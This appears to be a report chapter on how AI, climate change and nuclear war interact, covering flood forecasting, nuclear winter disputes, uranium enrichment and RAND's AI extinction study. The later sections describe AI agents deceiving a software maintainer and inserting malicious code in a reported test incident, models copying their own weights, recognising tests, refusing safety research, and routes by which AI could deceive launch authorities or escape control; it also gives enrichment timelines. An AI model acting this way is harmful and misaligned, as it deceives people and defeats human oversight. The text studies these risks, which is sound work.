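AI weather forecasts can also help protect people from the warming that does happen. Conventional forecasting uses supercomputers to solve equations for the movement of air and water. AI models instead learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Once trained, they can produce a forecast in minutes on far less hardware.

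AI flood forecasting has produced one of the clearest measured results. Many rivers in poor countries have no gauges, so forecasters have little local data. Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google trained a model on rivers with gauges and tested it on rivers left out of the training data. They reported in *Nature* in 2024 that its forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as a leading global system's same-day estimates. Stern and colleagues report that Google now issues flood alerts in more than 80 countries, and they estimate that 1.5 billion people are exposed to flooding.

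Five days is enough to move people, animals and stored grain if the warning reaches people and they have somewhere to go. In 1970, a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. After the country built shelters and a network of volunteers to spread warnings, Cyclone Amphan killed fewer than 50 people there in 2020. The storms differed, but better forecasts alone could not have reduced deaths that much. Warnings also cannot save a crop from a drought that lasts all season.

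AI forecasts may be least reliable for the disasters that matter most in a climate catastrophe, because such disasters have few precedents. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all the strongest hurricanes from a model's training data. When they tested the model on some of those hurricanes, it predicted weaker storms. It did better when they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, which suggests that it could apply what it had learned in one region to another. But a storm stronger than any on record would have no precedent in any region, so forecasters still need physics-based models to check AI predictions.

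## Chains that join climate change and nuclear war

Climate change could make nuclear war more likely, and a nuclear war would affect the climate. Researchers have proposed several chains of events that link the two, and AI plays a part in some of them. A whole chain is less likely than any single event in it, because every event has to happen. If a drought has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a border crisis, and 1 in 100 such crises leads to a nuclear attack, the drought has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a nuclear attack.

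### From drought to war between nuclear states

Most statistical studies find more violence in unusually hot periods. *Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2015) combined 55 studies of climate and violence. When the temperature was one standard deviation above normal, which happens about one year in six, conflict between groups was 11.3 per cent more common. A region with a 10 per cent chance of conflict in a normal year would have a chance of about 11.1 per cent in such a year.

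Halvard Buhaug and colleagues criticised an earlier version of this work in 2014. They argued that it selected its studies badly and averaged effects that were not comparable, and that research on the subject was inconclusive. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014) defended their result in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses*. A later update, *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, found smaller average effects that were still too large to attribute to chance. It covered 80 studies, according to World Commerce Review's *Climate change and conflict*.

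Even a firm link between hot years and fighting doesn't show what decades of gradual warming will do. Farmers can adapt to a slow change by planting other crops or moving away. But the heat may also exceed that of any past year, leaving no evidence of its effects.

Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, looked for what the opposing camps agreed on. They interviewed 11 leading scholars for six to eight hours each and then brought them together for two days. The group included Burke and Buhaug, who had been among the most vocal opponents in the debate, according to New Security Beat. The scholars' best estimates were that climate had influenced 3 to 20 per cent of the risk of armed conflict over the past century. They thought poverty, weak governments, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence mattered much more.

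They expected the influence to grow. On average, they gave a 13 per cent chance that 2°C of warming would substantially increase the risk of conflict, and a 26 per cent chance for 4°C. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10 to 50 per cent. Hulme objects in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage* that the study doesn't clearly separate climate from climate change. The figure of 3 to 20 per cent includes the effects of ordinary droughts and El Niño years, which would have happened without any emissions.

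A bigger limitation for nuclear risk is that the scholars considered only conflict within countries. Nobody could make a comparable statistical estimate for conflict between nuclear-armed states, because they have fought each other only a few times.

India and Pakistan are the usual example, because they share the Indus and its tributaries. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gave Pakistan most of the water in the three western rivers and India the three eastern ones. The treaty survived three wars, but India suspended its participation in April 2025, after the attack in Kashmir that led to that year's fighting. Pakistan's government said it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war. This crisis is poor evidence that climate change starts such crises, because it was caused by terrorism rather than drought, but it shows that a government may use water to pressure a rival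 once a crisis has begun.

India can't simply turn the rivers off. The treaty let it build storage for about 4.4 cubic kilometres on the western rivers, which carry roughly 167 cubic kilometres a year:

4.4 ÷ 167 × 365 ≈ 10 days of average flow

India has not built all of that storage, though it could now decide to build more. Even a few days' water matters to farmers at sowing time, and a sudden release during a flood could do a lot of damage. Warming increases the likelihood of both situations by making the monsoon more erratic and eventually shrinking the glaciers that feed the rivers.

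AI forecasts could help Pakistan tell whether a river is low because of a dry season or because India has closed a dam. If both governments trusted a forecast that low snowfall would cut the Chenab's flow by 30 per cent, Pakistan would have less reason to blame India for a fall of that size. But such forecasts work better with measurements from upstream, and the suspension of the treaty interrupted the regular exchange of river data. Disinformation, such as a fabricated video of Indian engineers shutting a dam's gates, could increase Pakistan's suspicion of India, which is already high. During the floods of August 2025, India passed warnings to Pakistan through diplomats, and a Pakistani minister still accused India of using water as a weapon.

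The evidence indicates that climate has a modest effect on violence inside poor countries. Its effect on crises between nuclear-armed states is unknown, but in South Asia it is probably much smaller than the effect of terrorism and the dispute over Kashmir.

### Smoke, cold and lost harvests

How much the smoke from burning cities would cool the climate depends on how high it rises. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere in about a week, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, soot can last for years. Sunlight heats the black particles, which warm the surrounding air, and the rising air carries the soot higher. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight, so the surface cools, less rain falls and growing seasons get shorter. The heating also destroys ozone, which lets more harmful ultraviolet light through.

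In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would go hungry after a nuclear war. The table shows three of their six scenarios. For comparison, the bomb dropped on Hiroshima had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

| Soot in the stratosphere | War | Killed directly | Fall in crop calories | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
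| 5 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 7% | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 164 million | Up to 50% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 360 million | About 90% | 5.3 billion |

The largest war would cool the world by more than the roughly 5°C that separated the last ice age from today. Australia and New Zealand would do better than most countries, though Xia and colleagues expect refugees would try to reach them.

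The last column depends on politics as well as the weather. It assumes that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain that now feeds livestock. After the smallest war, the world would still produce enough for everyone if people shared it equally. There would be enough even with 47 million tonnes of soot if sharing were perfectly equal, households wasted nothing and all feed crops went to people. Neither a complete end to trade nor perfectly equal sharing is likely. Governments restricted food exports during the much milder shortages of 2008 and 2022, but they did not end trade.

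Reaching 5.3 billion also requires the attackers to use most of their weapons. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, suggests that states would more plausibly use about half their arsenals. The 2,000 warheads in its largest scenario would produce about 68 million tonnes of soot, assuming the same amount per weapon. The total would be lower if many hit missile silos in open country, where there is less to burn.

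### How much soot would rise

These famine estimates all start with soot already high in the atmosphere, but scientists disagree about how much would get there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares two teams that used the same climate model to study the same war, fought with 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons. In 2014, Michael Mills and colleagues predicted a nuclear winter. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), by a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found no nuclear winter.

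| | Mills and colleagues | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| What burns | Dense Indian and Pakistani cities | A suburb of Atlanta |
| Soot | 5 million tonnes | 3.7 million tonnes |
| Starting height | About 9 to 13.5 km | Mostly below 9 km |
| What happens to the soot | 60–70% reaches the stratosphere within weeks | 78% of the soot at low levels rains out within two months |
| Result | The coldest average temperatures in 1,000 years | Slight cooling for up to five years |

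The teams' soot totals differ by only a quarter, so most of their disagreement is about the soot's height. When the Los Alamos team started its simulation with the same soot as Mills, at the same height, it got similar cooling.

How high smoke rises depends largely on how much there is to burn. In a *firestorm*, many fires merge into one column of rising hot air that can lift smoke very high. Firestorms need at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre. Robock and colleagues calculated that the suburb the Los Alamos team simulated had less than 1 gram, while every Indian and Pakistani city in the Mills scenario had enough. They also objected that the team had simulated only 40 minutes of fire, in dry air. The dry air matters because moisture condensing in a plume releases heat, which can lift the plume several kilometres higher.

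The Los Alamos team ran new simulations with more fuel and stood by its conclusion. It also has a good argument about modern cities, which contain a lot of concrete. Collapsing concrete buildings bury their contents, which then smoulder for lack of oxygen. Each side can cite a historical example, since Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not.

In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues simulated fires with different amounts of fuel. When each fire burned 1 gram per square centimetre, the world did not cool. When 100 fires each burned 16 grams per square centimetre, soot reached the stratosphere and blocked sunlight for about four years, which is about half as long as in some earlier studies, or less. Measuring how much fuel would burn in Lahore or Mumbai could therefore settle much of the dispute. The National Academies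 call the fuel in cities "poorly characterized".

Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university scientists tend to predict severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He suspects that the laboratories' interests affect their judgement, because the threat of nuclear winter makes even a successful first strike look suicidal. But Wagman and colleagues work at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory, and their results support severe effects if the fires are large enough.

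Large wildfires provide a partial test of nuclear winter theory. The National Academies estimate that about a quarter of the smoke particles from Australia's 2019–20 fires reached the stratosphere, though the uncertainty is nearly as large as the estimate. Sunlight then heated some of the smoke, which rose from 14 to 30 kilometres, confirming that soot can lift itself. But only about 2.5 per cent of that smoke was black carbon, the part that absorbs the most sunlight, while some nuclear winter studies assume that smoke from a nuclear war would be entirely black carbon.

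Newer models still disagree. *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, from the University of Exeter, simulated 5 million tonnes of soot injected directly into the stratosphere and found that the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) simulated 12 million tonnes released somewhat lower down. More than two-thirds of that soot stayed too low to last and was gone within a year. The world was 0.36°C warmer in the first summer, then slightly cooler for a long period. Doubling the soot to 24 million tonnes more than tripled the cooling six to fifteen years after the war, because more of the soot rose too high for rain to wash it out. The model represents the stratosphere only coarsely, so other teams need to check the result. A United Nations panel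 is due to report on the subject in 2027.

A large nuclear war between the United States and Russia would probably cause a worldwide famine, even if the most alarming estimates are several times too high. It is uncertain whether a smaller nuclear war in South Asia would do the same. Neither war would solve global warming, because the carbon dioxide would still be in the air after the soot had gone.

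### New reactors and uranium enrichment

AI's demand for electricity could also increase nuclear danger. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy about 1.1 gigawatts, the output of the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois, for 20 years. That October, Google agreed to buy power from Duane Arnold, a closed reactor in Iowa, so that its owner could reopen it. In January 2026 Meta signed deals with three companies for up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035, some of it from new types of reactor.

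New reactors need extra uranium, but buying power from a plant that is already running does not add to demand. Technology companies' plans include 45 gigawatts of small reactors. If all of these opened, the world's nuclear capacity would grow by about 11 per cent, and demand for enriched uranium would grow by a roughly similar share.

Companies are already expanding uranium enrichment, mainly because of Russia. Russia used to supply about a quarter of the enriched uranium for American reactors, but Congress banned those imports in 2024, with exceptions until the end of 2027. In January 2026 the US Energy Department awarded $2.7 billion to three companies to enrich uranium in the United States. AI strengthens the case for these plants, but the government would want most of them anyway.

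The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. They raise the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to 3–5 per cent for most reactors and about 90 per cent for weapons. Most of the work comes early, when there is the most unwanted uranium to remove. Engineers measure this work in *separative work units*. Enriching a year's fuel for one large reactor takes roughly 120,000 units, and the same amount of work could turn natural uranium into material for about 22 bombs.

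The table shows how long a small plant, with a capacity of 5,000 units a year, would take to make enough uranium for one bomb, which the IAEA puts at 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

| Starting material | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium needed | Work (units) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.7% | 6,100 kg | 5,400 | 13 months |
| Ordinary reactor fuel | 4.5% | 660 kg | 1,300 | 3 months |
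| Fuel for some new reactors | 19.75% | 130 kg | 440 | 1 month |

Several designs that technology companies are backing use fuel enriched to nearly the level in the bottom row. R. Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2024 that a state might build a crude bomb from several hundred kilograms of such fuel without enriching it further. They recommended limiting enrichment to 10 to 12 per cent.

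Current safeguards do not fully reflect this danger. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of unused weapons material within a month, but allows a year for uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. Inspectors visit enrichment plants much more often than that, but a government that seized fuel from a reactor and had a small secret enrichment plant could enrich the fuel to weapons grade long before the year was up.

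The United States already has nuclear weapons, so the main proliferation risk from building more reactors there is that other countries will import the new fuel or build their own enrichment plants. In November 2025 the US government said it had finished negotiating nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia and would support a process leading to civil enrichment in South Korea. Both countries wanted to enrich uranium long before the AI boom.

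Studies disagree about whether civil nuclear power leads to weapons programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to start them. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb, partly because such programmes attract attention and make sanctions more damaging. The type of technology probably matters more than the number of reactors. Building an enrichment plant brings a country much closer to a bomb, but importing ordinary fuel and returning the waste, or storing it under inspection, helps little. So far AI has mainly encouraged reactors in countries that already have nuclear weapons, so its contribution to proliferation is small.

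### If solar geoengineering stopped suddenly

No country is using solar geoengineering on a large scale. If one did, it would have to keep replacing the particles, which last only one to several years in the stratosphere, far less time than carbon dioxide. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, describe how a war, pandemic or other disaster could stop the programme. The temperature would then rise rapidly towards the level it would have reached without geoengineering, and the survivors would face a second disaster.

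This rapid rise is called *termination shock*. If geoengineering had been offsetting 1.5°C of warming and 1°C of it returned within ten years, the world would be warming four or five times as fast as it is now. Farmers and wildlife would have much less time to adjust. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* adds that the rise might set off larger changes, such as the collapse of the Atlantic current that warms Europe.

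Short interruptions would do much less harm. If the particles last one year on average, the share left after *t* years is:

share left = e⁻ᵗ

About 78 per cent of the aerosol would remain after three months, 37 per cent after one year and 5 per cent after three. The oceans also take time to warm. In 2018, Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued from this delay that termination shock is less likely than people often assume. Governments would have months to restart the programme and a strong reason to do so. Several countries could keep spare aircraft, and many could afford to take over. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that same year that a programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years and use fewer than 100 aircraft.

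Parker and Irvine's argument works well for a strike, an accident or a terrorist attack on one airfield, but less well for a nuclear war, which could destroy airfields, factories and the governments that would have to cooperate. If a lot of the war's soot reached the stratosphere, the world would first get colder and then, as the soot and the reflective particles disappeared, much warmer. If little soot rose that high, as the Los Alamos team expects, the warming would begin almost at once.

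In a summary published by IEET, an American institute that studies new technologies, Baum reduces the decision about geoengineering to a comparison of two probabilities. Suppose that without geoengineering, climate change has a 2 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe this century. Geoengineering removes that risk, but there is a 10 per cent chance that some disaster stops the programme for years, and a 30 per cent chance that the sudden warming then turns a survivable disaster into a global catastrophe. The combined risk is 3 per cent, which is worse than going without geoengineering. If spare aircraft in several countries cut the chance of a long interruption to 2 per cent, the combined risk falls to 0.6 per cent, and geoengineering becomes the safer choice. These numbers are invented, but they show why the danger of nuclear war should affect decisions about geoengineering. If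 a smaller programme that hid only 0.3°C of warming stopped, much less warming would return.

### What a nuclear war would do to AI

The effect on AI would depend on where the bombs fell. A war between India and Pakistan would destroy few of the factories that make AI chips. A war involving the United States, China or Russia could stop production of the best chips for years, because a few sites have no substitute. These include the factories in Taiwan and those of the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

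Chipmakers have coped with smaller shocks. Two Ukrainian companies produced about half of the purified neon used in chip factories until Russia's invasion in 2022, when both stopped work. Manufacturers kept going with stockpiles and other suppliers. ASML would be much harder to replace, because its machines contain parts from hundreds of specialised firms. The National Academies warn that a nuclear war could also spread failures through supply chains, finance and communications far from the fighting.

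Chips that survived would keep working for some time. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days, a rate of roughly 9 per cent a year. If every such fault were permanent and nobody could buy replacements, about half of the chips would still work after seven years:

0.91⁷ ≈ 0.52

Electricity would probably run short first. A damaged grid would have to serve hospitals, water pumps and food stores before data centres. Developers could still keep copies of their trained models on disks in many countries, and much of the knowledge to build new ones is public. A large nuclear war would therefore delay AI, perhaps by decades, but not end it.

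A delay would not necessarily make AI safer. It could give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced systems, but many of them might be dead and their institutions destroyed. A government that had lost most of its data centres might also reserve the rest for its armed forces and deploy AI with little testing.

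## Deliberate use of nuclear weapons or the climate by an AI system

An AI system might also try to destroy humanity by using nuclear weapons or altering the climate. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines whether this could work.

### A hypothesis to refute

Michael Vermeer describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. The researchers then tried to disprove it by working out how AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They gave no probability because they doubted that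 such estimates help policymakers.

A disaster could kill almost everyone without causing extinction. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of them would leave 820,000. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disaster would have to kill all but one person in every 1.6 million.

The test also could not prove the hypothesis. One convincing scenario would refute it, but failing to find one would show only that three researchers found none among the three kinds of threat they examined.

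### Launching every warhead

The study considers three ways AI could bring about nuclear use, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI system could deceive the people with launch authority, using stories about an enemy's intentions or false sensor data. Or it could break into the launch systems through their computer networks.

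The researchers then supposed that an AI had launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. This overstates what an AI could launch, since most of those warheads are in storage or waiting for dismantlement. Even so, they concluded that some people would probably survive. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland with fallout. The fires would also produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

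RAND researchers found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons. This conclusion does not depend on optimistic estimates of nuclear winter. In the worst famine estimate, for a war with 4,400 weapons, roughly a billion people would still have food. A larger attack would kill more of them, but to cause extinction it would have to kill nearly all of that billion, including people in the places least affected by the cold.

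### Heating the planet

Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. But industry already makes gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The study concludes that enough of these gases could, in principle, make the whole planet too hot for people. It calls this a "true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its hypothesis.

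AI's part in this scenario is less clear, because the danger comes from the gases, which a group of people could in principle release without AI. The researchers admit they do not know how AI would help. At a minimum, the system would have to organise manufacturing on a huge scale and hide both the work and its effects.

Hiding the scheme in the RAND study would be difficult because scientists regularly measure what is in the air. In 2018 they reported that someone was making a banned ozone-destroying gas. Other researchers traced much of it to eastern China within about a year, and emissions then fell. Production had gone on for several years before the 2018 report, so detection can be slow, but the RAND scheme would leave a far larger trace. Warming also takes time, which would give governments a chance to find the source.

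The researchers could not determine whether pathogens were likely to cause extinction, and they could not rule it out. Their hypothesis therefore clearly held only for nuclear weapons. Vermeer's summary, that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, could be true even if the hypothesis is false.

The researchers also note that an attacker could combine methods, and that survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. This helps explain why Vermeer recommends cutting nuclear arsenals to reduce the risk of extinction, even though his team found that nuclear weapons alone could not cause it. He also wants restrictions on the most potent warming gases.

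### What such a system would need

According to the study, none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as launch systems or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

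If it lacked any one of them, Vermeer's team concluded, the attempt would fail.

No published test has found a model with the objective of causing human extinction. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to help with the research. This is only partly reassuring, because leading models now regularly recognise that they are being tested, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence. A person could also give a model this objective. In 2023 someone told ChaosGPT, an agent built on GPT-4, to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons online and posted about them on Twitter, but got no further.

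The evidence on *physical control* changed in 2026. One of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests is a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery in a factory or power station, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. Nuclear command systems are much harder targets. However, an AI system might not need to hack anything if its owner had already connected it to the machinery.

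The most striking evidence is for *persuasion and concealment*. In late July 2026, AISI ran cyberattack tests with access to the real internet and some safety filters off. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, 2026). *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. Nobody had told them to deceive the maintainer. However, AISI noticed the problem within three days of the first run, and a plan to end humanity would have to stay hidden for much longer.

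*Operating without people* looks furthest away. The International AI Safety Report describes a laboratory study in which a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to new servers, but says that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers from a cloud company. A system that could copy itself perfectly would still need electricity. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records the argument that an AI system which still relied on human infrastructure would stop running if civilisation collapsed, while some people would survive. The RAND researchers similarly expect that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down in a severe enough pandemic.

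That protection would weaken if robots took over the maintenance. RAND warns in a separate paper on robotics that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. The robots would also have to run mines, factories and power stations well enough to build their own replacements, which no existing robots can do. But an AI system that could stay hidden would not need to act until robots had that ability.

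The academic evidence behind these comparisons is weaker than the number of papers suggests. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. They called the evidence for strategic deception, persuasion and self-preservation "weakly plausible" and the evidence for self-copying "speculative", because the two studies of self-copying disagreed. These labels describe the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger. No study showed convincingly that its results would hold outside the laboratory. The review covers only models released by mid-2025, so it does not cover the hacking results or the July incident.

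The International AI Safety Report judged in February 2026 that existing models were not capable enough to cause a loss of control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated that judgement in August. The judgement may not remain true for long. The February report said that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a 3.3-fold increase each year. AISI cites a more recent doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, which is a more than sevenfold increase each year.

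### Takeover without extinction

A month after the RAND study, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to human survival, published a rebuttal called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. At the same ratio, an AI system could take over today's world by killing about a million people, and could then cause extinction by any method over any length of time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also treats human extinction as the likely result of losing control to AI with the wrong goals.

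The example is weaker evidence than the Observatory suggests. The Germans had already invaded the Netherlands and had an army ready to occupy it. The Blitz killed about 43,000 people in Britain, nearly one in a thousand, and Britain did not surrender, so the death toll alone is a poor guide to whether people will give in. But the general point is right. If an AI system ruled or ruined the world, that would be a catastrophe even if it never came close to killing everyone, and so would a nuclear war that spared a billion people.

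Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, partly defend the RAND study's narrow focus on extinction. They distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse and from a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Evidence that AI could cause one of these does not show that it could cause the others. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody would stop the process and why no scattered group would survive or adapt. Because these outcomes differ, the RAND study's doubts about extinction are not evidence that collapse or a permanent loss of influence is unlikely.

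Public debate often mixes these outcomes together. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" can mean any of the three. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the probability of doom at 10 to 20 per cent, which he calls a wild guess, but this does not necessarily mean he disagrees with Vermeer about extinction.

An assessment by RAND (2024) for the US Department of Homeland Security covered both existential risks and lesser global catastrophes, with AI among the causes. The narrow scope of RAND's 2025 study is therefore a reason not to quote it alone, but it is not a flaw in the study's reasoning.

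### Plans that nobody has thought of

The Observatory also objects that the researchers gave no reason why a future AI system would limit itself to three methods. They were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers a wider range of futures in which most or all people die, including some unintentional ones. An AI system might also use a technology that does not exist yet.

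One reader of the rebuttal replied that even a superhuman system would have only a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of a better strategy. The Observatory's article gives none. The reply is persuasive about physical limits, since greater intelligence can't increase the energy in a warhead or bring eight billion people within its range. It is weaker about limits that come from what people currently know how to build. The RAND result on nuclear weapons should therefore hold against a much more intelligent opponent, but the hypothesis that *no* scenario exists goes far beyond what three case studies can support.

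Naming specific scenarios lets governments prepare for them, for example by monitoring the air for dangerous gases and keeping launch systems off ordinary networks. They cannot take such specific precautions against a plan that nobody can describe, so the available protection is to control the AI system itself. The Observatory is therefore right that Vermeer rejects a halt to AI development too easily. He argues that people value AI's benefits too much to give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe, but his study measured neither the benefits nor the catastrophe's probability.

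### Persuading people instead of controlling machines

The Observatory thinks an AI system could use the media to manipulate people into not resisting, or steal money and hire people to do whatever it could not do itself. The RAND researchers did include persuasion among their four requirements, and deception is one of their routes to nuclear war. The two groups disagree about how far such influence over people can replace other capabilities. In the pathogen scenario, for example, the researchers expect AI to need capable robots, while the Observatory thinks hired people would be enough.

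An AI system could start a nuclear war by persuading people, with almost no control of the hardware. An American president can order a launch alone, so a system that convinced him the country was under attack would not have to break into anything. In the July incident, agents used the same approach on a tiny scale when they put pressure on a software maintainer. Human helpers would be much less useful to a system trying to cause extinction, because they would die or stop working as society collapsed, and the system would have to find the last survivors without them.

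### Fighting a rogue AI

An AI system could raise the risk of nuclear war without trying to end humanity, because governments would have to respond to it. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four exercises in which players acted as members of the US National Security Council. The players first learned of a huge cyberattack whose source was unknown. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Many players said that the United States currently lacked the means to respond.

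Their preferred response depended on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system, and the responses were incompatible. In a real crisis, the days before the government knew who was responsible could be the most dangerous. If power and water systems were failing and officials suspected China, they might retaliate against a nuclear-armed country that had not attacked them.

The response to a correctly identified AI system could also involve nuclear weapons. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures: the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools sent against the rogue system. In principle, one country could carry them out quickly and without consulting others. But other countries' early-warning systems could detect the missile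 carrying the nuclear weapon, and their leaders would have minutes to decide whether the target was really an AI system.

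## Adding the risks together

Combining the links in one estimate means giving each event a probability and working out how one event changes the chance of another. The arithmetic is simple, but finding good probabilities is much harder.

### Independent risks and linked risks

If catastrophes are independent, so that one makes the others neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one is:

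P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Each bracket is the chance of avoiding one catastrophe, and multiplying them gives the chance of avoiding all of them. Two risks of 10 per cent each give a 19 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, not 20, because adding them would count the 1 per cent chance that both happen twice.

A shared cause can make two catastrophes tend to happen together. If two independent 10 per cent risks instead always happened together, the chance of at least one would fall from 19 to 10 per cent, while the chance of both would rise from 1 to 10 per cent. A shared cause therefore doesn't raise the chance of at least one catastrophe unless it also makes one of them more likely than forecasters had assumed.

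When one event causes another, the estimate needs conditional probabilities. Let A be a crisis caused by AI and N a nuclear war, and read the vertical bar as "given":

P(N) = P(N | A) × P(A) + P(N | not A) × (1 − P(A))

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI-driven crisis. Nuclear war has a 10 per cent chance if the crisis happens and a 2 per cent chance if it doesn't:

0.10 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.028

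The risk of war is 2.8 per cent with AI and would be 2 per cent without it, so AI raises the risk by 40 per cent. Wars that follow an AI crisis account for 1 percentage point of the 2.8, but AI adds only 0.8 points because 0.2 points come from wars that would have happened anyway.

AI may also prevent wars, for example by helping officers recognise false alarms. If it cut the risk without a crisis from 2 to 1.5 per cent, the total risk would be 2.35 per cent, still higher than without AI. AI would have to cut the risk without a crisis by 44 per cent, to 1.1 per cent, to cancel the harm from the crises.

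Emissions from data centres add to warming rather than causing a single event. Their contribution to the risk of climate catastrophe is the extra warming multiplied by the extra risk per degree.

### Counting the same war twice

Suppose AI also has a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without nuclear weapons. A list of dangers might then put the risk from AI at 4 per cent and the risk from nuclear war at 2.8 per cent, which add up to 6.8 per cent. But both figures include the 1 percentage point from nuclear wars that follow an AI crisis, so the true total is about 5.8 per cent.

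| How the list is sorted | AI | Nuclear war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By what starts the catastrophe | 4% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| By what kills people | 3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Mixed | 4% | 2.8% | 6.8% (wrong) |

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) raise a similar problem. He put the total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6, and thought that about a tenth of it would disappear if the great powers knew they would never fight each other. That tenth is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times his estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war. Most of it comes from dangers he had already listed, such as AI and engineered diseases, which war would make worse. Adding great-power war to his list separately would count those dangers twice.

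### Published estimates

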